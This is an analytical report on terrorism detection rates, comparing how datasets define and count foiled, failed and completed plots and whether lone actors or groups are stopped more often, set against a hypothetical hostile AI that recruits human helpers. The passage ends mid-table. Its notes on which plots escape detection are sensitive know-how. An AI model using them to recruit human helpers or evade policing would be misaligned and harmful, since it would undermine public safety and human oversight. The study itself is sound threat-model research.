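# How often small clandestine groups and lone attackers are detected before they act, and what this implies for policing people who would help a hostile AI

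## What counts as detection, and the question about AI

Terrorism is the use or threat of violence by people outside government to achieve a political, religious or social goal through fear. Attackers usually prepare in secret and in small numbers, and police forces and security services try to find them before they act. Most research on terrorism counts attacks. START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, runs the Global Terrorism Database, which lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) gives the database's rules. A few researchers have studied plots that never became attacks. Petter Nesser of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment began listing jihadist plots in Europe in 2003, as he recalls in a keynote published by the University of Oslo, and his master's thesis on European terrorism included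 no completed attacks. Researchers can use lists like his to study how often the authorities find attackers before they act.

Suppose an AI system became hostile to people in general and nearly everyone opposed it. A few people might still help it out of conviction, for money, or because of a private grudge. In this report, a helper is someone who knowingly acts for a hostile AI against other people. The question about AI is whether the authorities could find helpers before they acted. The case is hypothetical, so there are no records of it. Terrorism is the closest well-documented case of a few people acting secretly against a majority that opposes them, so its records are a sensible place to start. The comparison may turn out to be poor, and it needs its own test once the record on terrorism is clear.

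### Plots and how they end

A plot is a plan for an attack on which someone has begun to act, whether or not the attack takes place. Talk alone does not make a plot, but researchers disagree about how much more is needed. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), which lists ideologically motivated crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2021, requires at least one practical step, such as trying to get a weapon or watching a target. It uses people who only made threats as a comparison group. A newer American database, which covers school and workplace attacks as well as terrorism, has a stricter rule for plots that somebody stopped. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2026) requires the plotters to have picked out a possible target and taken a preparatory step, which can be writing a manifesto. A man who buys a rifle and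 tells friends that he will shoot "somebody in government" could therefore count as a plotter in the 2023 study but not in the newer database, because his target may be too vague.

Nesser looks for evidence of a jihadist intention, material preparation, and either a specified target or a clear official statement that an attack was coming. He then grades each plot by how well the sources document the perpetrator, the target and the preparation. A plot goes in his first category if all three are well documented and in his second if two are. He excludes any case in which all three are doubtful.

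A plot can end in several ways. The authorities foil it if they stop it before the attack. It fails if the plotters attempt the attack but an error or malfunction defeats them. They complete it if they carry out the attack, and abandon it if they lose interest or their nerve.

Not all the datasets use these ordinary meanings. The table applies four sets of published rules to five possible endings of an invented case, in which two friends build a bomb in a garage and plan to leave it at a railway station. Three of the sets are START's, including one from its study of 121 plots, *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017).

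| What happens | Plain term | START, jihadist plots | START, T2V | Nesser | START, Global Terrorism Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest the friends in the garage | Foiled | Foiled | Foiled | Foiled | Not listed |
| Police stop their car on the way to the station | Foiled | Foiled | Foiled | Foiled | Listed as an unsuccessful attack |
| They plant the bomb and it does not go off | Failed | Failed, and arguably completed as well | Failed | Launched attack | Listed as an unsuccessful attack |
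| The bomb goes off and hurts nobody | Completed | Completed and successful | Successful | Launched attack | Listed as an attack |
| They lose their nerve and take the bomb apart | Abandoned | Failed | Failed | Foiled | Not listed |

The first two rows describe the same people with the same bomb, perhaps an hour apart. The Global Terrorism Database counts an event only when the attackers are "out the door" and on their way, so the timing of the arrest determines whether it records an attack. In the third row, the jihadist-plot study can label the plot both "completed" and "failed", because START codes the two independently. The friends did everything they had planned, but their device didn't work. In the last row, START codes a change of heart as a failure, while Nesser's chronology counts it as a foiled plot. "Foiled" in that chronology covers plots that derail for any reason before the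 attack, including the plotters' own blunders.

If one friend's sister talks him out of the attack, START would record a foiled plot even though no authority foiled it, because its definition includes interventions by family, friends and the public. In the newer database, START counts an assassination as successful only if the intended victim dies, but counts a bombing as successful if the bomb explodes, even if it harms nobody. If the friends had built four bombs and set them off at four stations at about the same time, that would be one plot in ordinary speech but four incidents in the Global Terrorism Database. Nesser mentions that he and a colleague had to merge sequential attacks before they could compare attack lists with plot lists.

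Official statistics have the same problem. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) from Europol, the EU's police agency, counts 45 "terrorist attacks" in 2025, but that total includes foiled and failed attacks, and just under half were completed. Each member state classifies incidents under its own law. Europol and the Global Terrorism Database count different things as "attacks", so their totals are not directly comparable.

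### Who plots, and who tells

A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without direction or material help from others. A pair, or dyad, is two people who plot together outside any larger group. A cell is a small group that plots together and limits its contact with others, so that an arrest elsewhere in the movement reveals as little as possible about it. Leaderless resistance is a strategy in which individuals and cells across a movement act for a shared cause without orders or links between them. A lone actor may share the cause of such a movement without ever having met anyone else in it.

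Studies differ on how isolated an attacker must be to count as alone. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, a study of a tool for judging how dangerous such people are, describes them as outside any large cell or organization but inspired by like-minded people online and face to face. START uses a much narrower category, the "lone wolf", who has no direct guidance from outside and no face-to-face dealings with conspirators or with people he believes to be of the same mind. That last condition excludes a man whose only accomplice was an undercover officer, because he believed the officer was of the same mind. It also helps explain why START finds far more one-person plots than lone wolves. Anyone comparing two studies of lone attackers has to check their definitions first, because a wide definition includes people with contacts, and contacts are one way the authorities hear of plots.

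Leakage is a plotter's disclosure of intent to other people before acting. It can be a boast to a friend or a post online, and people may take it for a joke. Researchers also study leakage in other kinds of violence; *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* looks for factors associated with it among people who committed mass shootings. The initial lead is the first piece of information that brings a plot to the authorities' attention. Leakage becomes an initial lead only if somebody passes it on, and an initial lead can also come from an investigation of something else.

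An informant is a person inside or near a plot who reports to the authorities. An undercover officer is a member of the police or a security service who poses as a sympathizer. Writers often group the two together, though an informant may have been a real participant in the plot, while the officer only pretends to be one. A subject of interest is someone a security service is investigating or has investigated. The term does not imply that the person is guilty or is currently being watched.

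### Noticing, recognizing, stopping

After an attack, newspapers often report that the attacker was "known to the authorities", which can mean many things. The word "detection" can refer to any of three achievements, and the authorities can manage one without the others.

The authorities notice a person when information about him reaches them for any reason. One of the two friends with the bomb might be in police files because of a bar fight, or because a relative once complained about his opinions. The authorities recognize a plot when one of them concludes that the person is preparing an attack. They stop it in time when they act on that conclusion before he attacks.

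Noticing is by far the easiest, and it happens on a large scale. The FBI had more than 2,000 domestic and 1,000 international terrorism investigations open, according to a 2021 report cited by Jensen and colleagues, who add that many of these cases will never lead to any move towards violence. Identifying the attackers is hard because the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait being searched for (here, the intent to attack), is low. Jensen and colleagues repeat an estimate by the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko that about one in a thousand people who sympathize with a terrorist organization's goal will act on it. A service with a perfect list of a million sympathizers would still have to pick out about a thousand names. All thousand would be "known to the authorities", even if the service had recognized none of them.

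A plot may also be detected long before it is stopped. START divides a plot into five stages: the plotters communicate their intent, acquire the means, practise, lay out a definite plan, and carry it out. For each American case, it recorded the stage at which the authorities or someone else discovered the plot and the stage the plot reached, and the two are often far apart. In a dozen cases the authorities knew of the plot from the first stage and let it run to the last. In most of these cases, undercover officers had given the suspect a dummy weapon and waited for him to use it. START suggests the authorities probably let plots run on because they needed evidence that would stand up in court.

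An arrest can also end a plot that nobody had recognized. START has a separate code for plots that came to light only "after the fact", for example through an arrest on other grounds. If police take one of the two friends into custody for the bar fight and find the bomb a week later, they have stopped the plot before recognizing it. That would be luck rather than skill at finding plotters, but in a table of outcomes it would look the same as a plot foiled after two years of patient work.

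For the AI question, the middle step may matter most, because a government might have information about nearly everybody and still be unable to tell a helper from the many people who only talk, ask odd questions or dislike their neighbours.

### The number nobody has

A detection rate is the number of plots the authorities stopped in time divided by the number of all plots. Researchers can estimate the first number, with some difficulty. Nobody observes the second, because a plot that is quietly abandoned or never discovered leaves no record.

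Suppose a country's records show 60 foiled plots, 10 failed and 30 completed. The obvious rate is

$$\frac{60}{60+10+30} = 60\%.$$

Now suppose that another 100 groups bought materials, quarrelled or got bored, and gave up without anyone noticing. The authorities then stopped 60 plots out of 200, or 30%. One could reasonably count only plots that would otherwise have reached an attempt, since those 100 groups were never going to hurt anybody. But that rule also excludes some of the 60 foiled plots, which would have fizzled out without police action. If it excludes 20 of them, the rate becomes 40 out of 80, or 50%. And if the security service broke up 50 further plots without telling the public (by deporting someone, say, or prosecuting a minor offence), the original calculation becomes 110 out of 150, or about 73%. All four figures describe the same imaginary country, and the records alone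 are not enough to tell which is right.

Real datasets have each of these problems. START concedes that public sources may omit what only intelligence agencies know. The data of Jensen and colleagues include only plotters who were arrested, charged or convicted, so they omit anyone whose family talked him out of a plot before that point. The number of foiled plots may also be too high. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl 2011) reports that organizations that study federal terrorism prosecutions in the United States think the government has exaggerated its claims of having foiled many plots. START mentions the complaint that some stings amount to entrapment. If that is true of a given case, the plot might not have existed without the officers who foiled it.

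Nesser trusts official claims more in democracies, where institutions check what security services may do, but he still advises scepticism. In his experience, many details come out when the press first reports a plot, then few until the trial, when the case can look quite different. A dataset that relies on the first reports will contain plots that turned out to be smaller at trial.

Completed attacks are easier to count because an explosion at a station gets into the papers, but they can still be missed. START requires at least one independent, high-quality source for each attack in the Global Terrorism Database and acknowledges that it records fewer attacks in places where such sources are scarce. An arson that the police attribute to bad wiring will not appear in any list of arson attacks. Secret sabotage is harder to count than a bombing meant to frighten the public, because the bomber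 usually wants people to know about the attack.

Some political scientists have begun to measure part of the gap. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley use the term "plot attrition" for the tendency of plots to derail, through police action or for other reasons, and ask whether research that leaves out foiled plots gives wrong answers about what causes terrorism. Counting known plots is better than counting only attacks, but it still misses the unknown ones. When a researcher writes that a country stops three plots in four, the figure covers only known plots, and it can differ between two countries because one has better police or because one has an interior ministry that publicizes more of the plots it stops.

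## How many plots are stopped

PIRUS-Plots, which Jensen and colleagues built for *The Mobilization Puzzle*, is the broadest of the datasets that list both attacks and stopped plots. They started from a file of 3,204 people who had radicalized in the United States, and searched news reports, court records and similar public sources for ideological crimes that these people had planned in advance between 1990 and 2021. They found 1,433, of which 232 were financial crimes, such as sending money to a terrorist organization, and 1,201 were plots to damage property or hurt people. The plotters include white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and animal rights activists.

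In 42.8% of the 1,201 plots, somebody used a weapon. The police, or someone who alerted them, stopped about half of the plots beforehand, and just over 8% failed, usually because of a mistake or a faulty device. A gunman who fires at a crowd and misses still counts as having used a weapon, so Jensen and colleagues also recorded whether the plotters got the immediate result they wanted. Just over 30% did.

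### Property and people

These averages combine three very different kinds of plot. In a property crime, the plotters aim to destroy or disable something while taking care not to hurt anyone, for example by attacking an empty building at night. Graffiti does not count. A low-casualty plot aims to harm fewer than four people, as most assassination plots do. A mass-casualty plot aims to harm four or more.

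| Outcome | Property crimes (243) | Low-casualty plots (284) | Mass-casualty plots (674) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foiled | 14.4% | 41.4% | 63.8% |
| Failed | 9.1% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Weapon used | 76.5% | 51.6% | 27.9% |
| Goal reached | 76.1% | 46.1% | 9.1% |

The authorities stopped nearly two thirds of the mass-casualty plots but only one in seven of the property crimes. The percentages imply that plotters used a weapon in roughly 188 of the 674 mass-casualty plots. In about 61 plots, or about two a year, they reached their goal, which the researchers set at four people killed or injured.

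Some of the gap is real, because a shooting at a public event is harder to prepare undetected than a fire in an empty building, and the FBI put most of its effort after 2001 into people who wanted to kill. But the coding rules widen the gap. When an attack hurt fewer than four people, or never took place, the researchers judged its type from the plotters' statements and their choice of target and weapon. A man who promises an informant a massacre is therefore counted as a foiled mass-casualty plotter, whether or not he could have carried it out.

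The property column probably overstates how often plots are foiled, because PIRUS-Plots leaves out people whom the authorities never caught, such as someone who burns down an empty building and gets away. People who shoot strangers in public rarely get away, so few of them are missing. If there were one unsolved property crime for each successful one in the data, the foiled share would drop from 14.4% to about 8%. The data probably miss some foiled sabotage too, since a prosecutor can charge a would-be arsonist with theft or trespass and never mention his ideological motive, but these cases seem unlikely to cancel out the unsolved fires. The true gap between property and mass-casualty plots may therefore be wider than the table suggests. This matters for AI because someone who wanted to help a hostile AI might do so through sabotage or theft and never try to kill anyone.

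### The fall since the 1990s

Jensen and colleagues write in their summary that the success rate, meaning the share of plots that reached their goal, fell from 48.4% in the 1990s to "a low of 25.4%" in the latest decade. Their chart by period is more detailed and shows a slightly different pattern.

| Outcome | 1990–2000 | 2001–2010 | 2011–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foiled | 40.7% | 42.3% | 55.7% |
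| Failed | 5.1% | 16.2% | 5.8% |
| Weapon used | 54.2% | 41.6% | 38.5% |
| Goal reached | 48.4% | 25.1% | 25.4% |

The rate in the last row fell between the first two periods and then stayed the same. Jensen and colleagues credit part of the fall to the expansion of federal counterterrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The FBI had 35 Joint Terrorism Task Forces (teams that combine federal agents and local police) before the attacks and more than 100 by 2005. Yet the foiled share hardly changed in those years, while the failed share tripled. In the last period the authorities stopped many more plots, but far fewer failed, and the share in which somebody used a weapon fell by only three points. Police in the 2010s may have been catching people whose bombs would not have gone off anyway, but we can't tell from the percentages.

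The other explanation that Jensen and colleagues give is that plotters began attempting different things, and their own figures allow a rough test of it. In the first period, property crimes made up about 40% of plots (leaving out financial crimes), low-casualty plots 20% and mass-casualty plots 40%. By the last period the shares were 12%, 23% and 65%. Much of the change came from the decline of environmental and animal rights extremism, whose followers had committed property crimes in 92% of their recorded cases, nearly half of them in the 1990s. Now give each kind of plot the same chance of reaching its goal throughout, using the overall rates, and let only the mix change. For the first period this gives

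$$0.40 \times 76.1 + 0.20 \times 46.1 + 0.40 \times 9.1 \approx 43\%$$

and for the last

$$0.12 \times 76.1 + 0.23 \times 46.1 + 0.65 \times 9.1 \approx 26\%.$$

The change in the mix of plots would by itself have produced a fall of about 17 points, and the actual fall was 23. For foiled plots, the same calculation gives a rise from about 40% to 53%, compared with an actual rise from 40.7% to 55.7%. The calculation is rough because the overall rates are averages over three periods in which policing changed. Still, it leaves little for better policing to explain. Plots to kill many people have always tended to fail, and they became the most common kind.

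Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Strom and colleagues of 150 plots from 1995 to 2012, which found that the United States thwarted plots more successfully after 2001 than in the six years before. Jensen and colleagues' own regression, which covers only violent plots, shows no statistically reliable change in weapon use after 2002, but the odds of plotters reaching their goal were 78% lower. The regression also controls for whether there was an informant or a tip from the public, so if policing improved mainly because the FBI recruited more informants, the regression leaves out part of that improvement.

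### Why the same study gives 70%

The same study also reports that 70% of plots fail, which does not match a weapon-use rate of 42.8%. Both numbers are correct, but they come from different samples. The 70% comes from a regression that excludes property crimes and counts each pairing of a person with a plot as a separate record, for a total of 1,532. If police arrest a cell of six people, their plot counts six times, while a lone gunman's plot counts once.

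The plotters used a weapon in 456 of these records, or 30%, and this claim counts all the others as failures, including plots that the police stopped. Based on the percentages in the first table, leaving out property crimes lowers the weapon-use rate from 42.8% to about 35%, and counting people rather than plots accounts for the remaining five-point drop to 30%. The plotters reached their goals in 19% of the records. The study also gives 30% as the share of all plots that reached their goal, which matches the share of person-plot records in which somebody used a weapon only by coincidence. Anyone quoting a success rate from this study should say which of the two it is and whether it includes arson.

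### Jihadist plots in the United States

Jihadist plots have been studied more than any other kind, and the foiled shares are higher. START classified 121 plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017 and found that 82% were wholly or partly foiled. Fifteen were wholly successful. Another ten partly succeeded, and nine of those were also partly foiled, as might happen if two attackers set out for different targets and police caught one on the way. Success and failure are often hard to tell apart, according to a book chapter on such plots published by Brookings (2016).

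The 82% is well above the rate of about 50% in PIRUS-Plots, but START counted only jihadists and treated partly foiled plots as foiled. Jensen and colleagues found that the authorities stopped jihadist plots more often than others, which they attribute to the priorities of counterterrorism officials after 2001.

The 82% may not hold for determined attackers. START recorded how far the plot got in 114 cases. In 44 of them, the plotters never got past talking about an attack or trying to acquire the means. The other 70 reached training, a definite plan or the attack itself. If all 25 plots with some success are among those 70, they make up 36% of that group, compared with 21% of the full list. Excluding the dozen plots, mostly stings, that the authorities let run to the last step raises the share to 43%.

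These adjustments go too far in one respect, because some of the 44 people or groups still looking for a weapon would have found one, and some men who fell for a sting would have found a real accomplice. But they show how much the foiled share depends on early-stage plots, whose outcome without police action is hardest to guess. Dahl's collection of 176 failed and thwarted plots from 1987 to 2010 gives no rate because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, it contains no successful attacks.

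START also collected 314 plots in allied countries over the same years. It notes, for example, that the number of plots rose steeply after 2010 in both sets, but its published breakdown of outcomes covers only the American plots. The best figures for Europe are Nesser's.

### Europe

*Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (Nesser, 2024) reports that plotters launched 41.8% of the plots recorded in Western Europe, so there were about 1.4 foiled plots for each launched one. The launched share of American mass-casualty plots is about 36% if failed attacks are counted along with those in which somebody used a weapon. The two figures are fairly close, although the teams used different rules and studied different continents. In both cases, the plots mostly aimed to kill.

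The sources behind such figures are uneven. Nesser's *Chronology of Jihadism in Europe 1994–2015* (2015), an earlier published list, draws mainly on media reports, with some court papers and expert interviews. A plot the press never heard about would have had little chance of being included.

Lists of attacks often miss the most dangerous plots. In *Foiled plots*, a keynote published by the University of Oslo, Nesser reports that there was more jihadist activity in Europe in 2018 than in any year before 2015 if foiled plots are counted. Attacks alone had fallen by about half from the levels of 2016 and 2017, and many people concluded that the threat was fading with the defeat of Islamic State. Dutch police that year arrested seven men who planned to attack a public event with automatic weapons and grenades while a car bomb went off elsewhere. The 2006 plot to blow up several airliners flying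 from Britain across the Atlantic is not in the Global Terrorism Database, because the British authorities arrested the plotters before they could act. Nesser reckons that this plot could have killed more people than jihadists had killed in Europe since the 1990s.

In the same keynote he gives rates of plot attrition. He and Hegghammer got these by comparing the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database with separate lists of plots, and they found yearly averages of about 50% for Europe and 75% for the United States. If the attrition rate is $a$, the number of foiled plots per attack is

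$$\frac{a}{1-a},$$

which is one for Europe and three for the United States. Nesser says two for Europe, which would need a rate of 67%. He may have been counting all plots per attack rather than foiled ones.

Attrition also varies by country. Nesser gives 74% for Britain and 41% for France. He mentions that Israel reported 70% for Palestinian suicide bombings in the first half of the 2000s, and that a study by his institute put the figure for Jordan at nearly 85%. Jordan's figure is probably the hardest of these for an outsider to check.

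### Why the difference matters for research

The British and French rates show how a study that counts only attacks can mislead. Suppose that jihadists start 100 plots in each country. At Nesser's rates, 26 of the British plots and 59 of the French ones become attacks. In this example, the countries differ only in how many plots the authorities stopped. But a researcher who counted only attacks would see a French problem more than twice the size of the British one and look for a cause, such as the French policy of assimilating immigrants. Nesser says that the real difference between the two countries also shrinks when foiled plots are counted.

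Political scientists usually look for factors that predict the number of attacks in a country, such as the type of government, economic development or migration. Hegghammer and Ketchley tested whether counting plots instead would change the results. They studied how plots and attacks correlate and analysed jihadism in Europe, and found that common research designs can give different results depending on which is counted. Adding a measure of each state's security capability did not solve the problem. One likely reason is that a general score for the strength of a country's police is a poor guide to whether its plotters chose bombs or knives, a choice that strongly affects whether the police stop them in time. Hegghammer and Ketchley recommend using plot data wherever they exist, though they acknowledge that these data also have limits.

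A government that sees few attacks may have few plotters or good police, and it cannot tell which from the attack figures alone. If it cuts the police budget because attacks have become rare, they may rise again if the police had been preventing them.

### MI5's count

The British Security Service, MI5, publishes a running total of the plots it helps stop. Its director general, Ken McCallum, said in a speech in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage attack plots since March 2017. Britain had at least ten terrorist attacks over the same period. Five took place in 2017, starting with the Westminster Bridge attack in March. They were followed by stabbings at Fishmongers' Hall in 2019 and at Streatham and Reading in 2020, and by the murder of the MP David Amess and a bombing outside a Liverpool hospital in 2021. The disrupted share is therefore at most about 81% (43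 of 53), and counting smaller incidents would lower it further.

This is close to Nesser's 74% for Britain, which covers only jihadists. MI5's figure is more impressive because it counts only late-stage plots, not everyone who told an informant that they would like to carry out an attack. But MI5 decides what counts as late-stage and does not publish the plots one by one, so outsiders cannot apply a stricter test, as they can with START's 121.

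### Europol's yearly totals

Europol's report on 2025 has the most recent official figures for the European Union. Ten member states reported 45 attacks, of which 22 were completed, 3 failed and 20 were foiled. The breakdown below comes from an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, *Raport o terroryzmie w UE. Dziesiątki ataków i setki zatrzymań*.

| Motive | Completed | Failed | Foiled |
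|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Right-wing | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| None assigned | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Overall, the authorities foiled 44% of plots. They foiled 63% of jihadist plots, a little above Nesser's long-run figure of 58.2%, but none of the twelve left-wing and anarchist attacks. Eleven of those twelve were in Italy, most were aimed at buildings and vehicles, and none caused casualties. The American cases, which different police forces collected, show the same gap between property crimes and plots to kill. Without the twelve left-wing and anarchist attacks, the foiled share rises to 61%. A country's foiled share therefore depends heavily on whether it has anarchists who attack property.

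The share of attacks that are foiled can also change without any change in what the police achieve. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) lists 58 attacks for 2024, of which 34 were completed, 5 failed and 19 were foiled. The foiled share rose from 33% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, although member states foiled only one more plot. It rose mainly because completed attacks fell by twelve, possibly for reasons unrelated to security services.

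In 2025, France reported eight foiled jihadist plots and two completed attacks, Austria reported six foiled plots and one attack, and Germany reported no foiled plots and four attacks. Differences in national law or reporting seem a likelier explanation for Germany's figures than a bad year for its police. The share of plots foiled in France, 80%, is twice the rate that Nesser gave for the country a few years earlier. With ten cases, the difference may be chance, or French services may have improved, or France may now report more of the plots it stops.

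### What the counts leave out

The figures so far cover plots that reached a public list, and arrest statistics give a sense of how much police work happens outside these lists. Member states arrested 486 people for terrorist offences in 2025, up from 449 in 2024. Reuters' *Europol* (2026) puts 347 of them in the jihadist category, compared with 24 jihadist plots and attacks. Most of the 486 were suspected members of terrorist organizations, and there is no way to know how many would have gone on to plan an attack. If a tenth of the jihadists had done so, each acting alone, the arrests stopped about 35 further plots before they began, more than twice the official number of foiled plots. If none had, the arrests have no bearing on the rate of interruption. Both are guesses, and the true rate depends on which is closer.

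Plots that a service keeps secret, perhaps to protect a source, make the published rate too low, while vague plots and stings make it too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and they probably differ by country. The FBI, which uses stings heavily and prosecutes the suspects, will have a longer public list of foiled plots than a service that prefers quiet warnings or deportations.

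Records of completed attacks also have gaps, which matter most for crimes against property. Even when the authorities know that a fire was deliberate, they may treat it as ordinary crime or, increasingly, class it as sabotage by a foreign state and send it to a different office. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found that the boundary between terrorism, organized crime and hostile state activity has become more important to practitioners. The services name Russia as the main state behind such activity and are growing more worried about sabotage of infrastructure. A man paid by a stranger abroad to set fire to a warehouse may not appear in a terrorism dataset, even if his preparations closely resemble those of an anarchist who sets the same kind of fire unpaid.

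The records also include many ambitious plots from earlier years that involved bombs and several conspirators, which gave the police more time and more evidence to find. The services that Lecerf and colleagues studied now report more low-complexity attacks, in which lone actors or small cells move quickly, use whatever is at hand and have often had little previous contact with the authorities. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks in the EU in 2025, most of them with simple weapons, and stabbing was the most common method across all 45 cases. A detection rate from the years of the airliner plot may therefore be a poor guide to how often the police detect a lone attacker with a knife.

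## Lone actors, pairs and groups compared

Many people who work on terrorism believe that lone attackers are the hardest to stop. The usual reason, given by the London policy institute Chatham House, is that people who act in isolation, without guidance or communications, are acutely difficult to detect. A group has to meet, exchange messages and divide up the work, and any member may be an informant, whereas someone planning alone doesn't have to tell anybody. The concern is fairly recent. According to CIDOB's *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe*, official reports on the European threat first mentioned lone attackers, briefly, in 2008. By 2012 they had a sub-section of their own, partly because Anders Breivik had killed 77 people in Norway the year before.

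One statistic that seems to support the belief doesn't show how often the police stopped lone or group plots. *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) cites research that by 2015 lone actors had carried out 25% of terrorist attacks in the United States, although they were only 6% of the perpetrators. If each lone actor carried out one attack, these percentages imply only that the average group attack involved about five people. To compare how often the police stopped each kind of plot, we need studies that include stopped plots and sort them by the number of plotters.

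### Convicted attackers in England and Wales

*An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) compared 143 people sentenced for extremist offences between 1983 and 2021, using specialist risk assessment reports that are not public. Of these people, 44 had acted alone, 20 in a pair and 79 in a group. According to Nottingham Trent University's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study*, 30% of the lone attackers completed their plan, compared with 40% of those in pairs and 41% of those in groups. The police and security services thwarted most plots of each kind.

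On these figures lone attackers did worst, contrary to common belief, but the gap is small for a sample of this size. The percentages correspond to about 13 of the 44 lone attackers and 32 of the 79 group members. If acting alone made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this wide a little more than one time in five. The real uncertainty is larger because Kenyon and colleagues counted people rather than plots, so arresting two or three large cells could move the group figure by several points.

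Kenyon and colleagues found that lone attacks became more prominent over time and group attacks less so, which means the lone attackers plotted, on average, more recently than the groups. If the police improved in the meantime, this difference in timing may also partly explain the lone attackers' lower rate.

A sample of convicted people also omits attackers who died. Between March 2017 and the end of 2021, when the sample ends, four lone attackers in Britain died during or just after their attacks, at Westminster, Fishmongers' Hall, Streatham and the Liverpool hospital. Adding them would raise the lone attackers' completion rate from 30% to about 35% (17 of 48). The four men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 and the three who attacked London Bridge in 2017 also died the same day, and adding them would raise the group rate to about 45% (39 of 86). This rough correction leaves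 the gap almost unchanged.

Plotters whom nobody caught are a bigger problem because we can't add them back to the data, and they could bias the completion rate in either direction. A lone plotter who loses interest and tells nobody will never appear in court, whereas a group that gives up leaves several people who might talk about it later. If many lone plotters give up this way, the true completion rate for lone actors is below 30%. But a lone arsonist whom the police never identify has completed his plan and is also missing from the data, which pushes the true rate up. The study can show how far convicted plotters got before the police arrested them, but not what share of lone plotters the police find.

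### Contacts, recruits and threats in the American data

Jensen and colleagues' regression on violent plots in the United States deals with some of these problems, because it compares plotters while controlling for factors such as the target, the type of plot and whether there was an informant. Lone actors account for 622 of its 1,532 records. A plot counts as successful if the plotters used a weapon, which they did in 30% of the records.

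The results come as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If an event has probability $p$, its odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so a 30% chance means odds of about 0.43. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, to 0.86, and that corresponds to a chance of 46%, not 60%. Jensen and colleagues describe many of their odds ratios as changes in "likelihood", which makes some effects sound larger than they are. The table applies the ratios to a plotter who would otherwise have had a 30% chance of using a weapon.

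| Characteristic of the plotter | Odds ratio | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Acted alone | 2.14 (not statistically significant) | 48% |
| Each further connection in his extremist network | 1.26 | 35% |
| Recruited others for the plot | 0.18 | 7% |
| Expressed a threat | 0.21 | 8% |
| Acquired a weapon | 9.93 | 81% |

Jensen and colleagues write that plotters who acquired a weapon were nearly ten times more likely to succeed. For this plotter, acquiring a weapon raises the chance of success less than threefold. Each further connection raises the odds by 26%, but his chance by only about five percentage points.

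The result for lone actors is not significant, but this does not show that acting alone has no effect. Given its standard error, the estimate is consistent with any odds ratio between about 0.8 and 5.8, so the plotter's chance of success could be anywhere between 25% and 71%. Lone actors might do slightly worse than group members or much better.

The estimate also depends heavily on what else is in the regression. With only the characteristics of the plotters included, the odds ratio for acting alone was 0.71, which suggests that lone actors were less successful, though this was not significant either. It rose to 2.14 after the researchers added variables for the target, the policing and the type of plot. One possible reason is that lone offenders are more likely to attempt mass-casualty attacks, which usually fail. They may look unsuccessful until the regression compares them with groups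 that attempted the same kind of attack.

Another difficulty is that the regression holds the number of connections constant when it estimates the effect of acting alone. It therefore compares a lone actor with a group member who has as many connections, although a member of a group of four has at least three by definition. A lone actor with no connections has odds 2.14 times those of a group member with none, but four connections, the average in the data, multiply the group member's odds by $1.26^4 \approx 2.5$. On these estimates, a lone actor with no connections and a group member with four have about the same chance.

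It is surprising that connections help plotters at all, since each one is a person who might go to the police. The finding on recruitment suggests an explanation. Plotters who tried to recruit others had odds 82% lower, even though the regression already accounts for informants and tips from the public. An old friend may supply a rifle or encouragement and is unlikely to call the police, whereas a new recruit might be horrified, or might be an undercover officer. The recruitment estimate is imprecise, however, and is consistent with the 30% chance falling to 2% or only to 28%. Connections, recruitment and acting alone all had no significant effect on whether plotters reached their goal, such as killing the intended victim. The odds ratio for acting alone was 0.71.

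Plotters who expressed a threat also had 79% lower odds of success, and 63% of the records include a threat. Part of this effect must be real, because people report threats, but part may come from how researchers learn about them. When the police foil a plot, prosecutors present what the plotter said in court, including what he told an informant. When an attacker dies at the scene, there is no trial, and a remark to a neighbour may never reach a newspaper. Threats are therefore easier to find in the records of failed plots, even if successful attackers made just as many.

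### Why other studies find the opposite

Schuurman and Carthy cite research that found lone actors are more likely than groups to carry out their attacks, because their methods are simpler and they prepare less. Their own study compares the lives of 45 lone actors and 58 group members and does not measure success. Jensen and colleagues cite a similar result from 88 far-right incidents in the United States between 1980 and 2002. But *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018), which has the same lead author as the first study, cites research that lone actors complete fewer of their attacks. The research behind that claim counted preparatory acts in 476 American incidents and found three times as many for groups as for lone actors. Researchers largely agree that lone actors prepare less, but disagree about whether this makes them more likely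 to complete their attacks.

European data are just as hard to reconcile. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) covers 98 plots from 30 countries between 2000 and 2014. It includes pairs and trios that nobody outside directed, but no larger groups.

| Plotters | Kenyon and colleagues: convicted people who completed their plan | Ellis and colleagues: plots that became attacks |
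|---|---|---|
| One | 30% of 44 | 76% of 79 |
| Two | 40% of 20 | 50% of 12 |
| Three | Not separate | 86% of 7 |
| Any larger group | 41% of 79 (all groups) | Not included |

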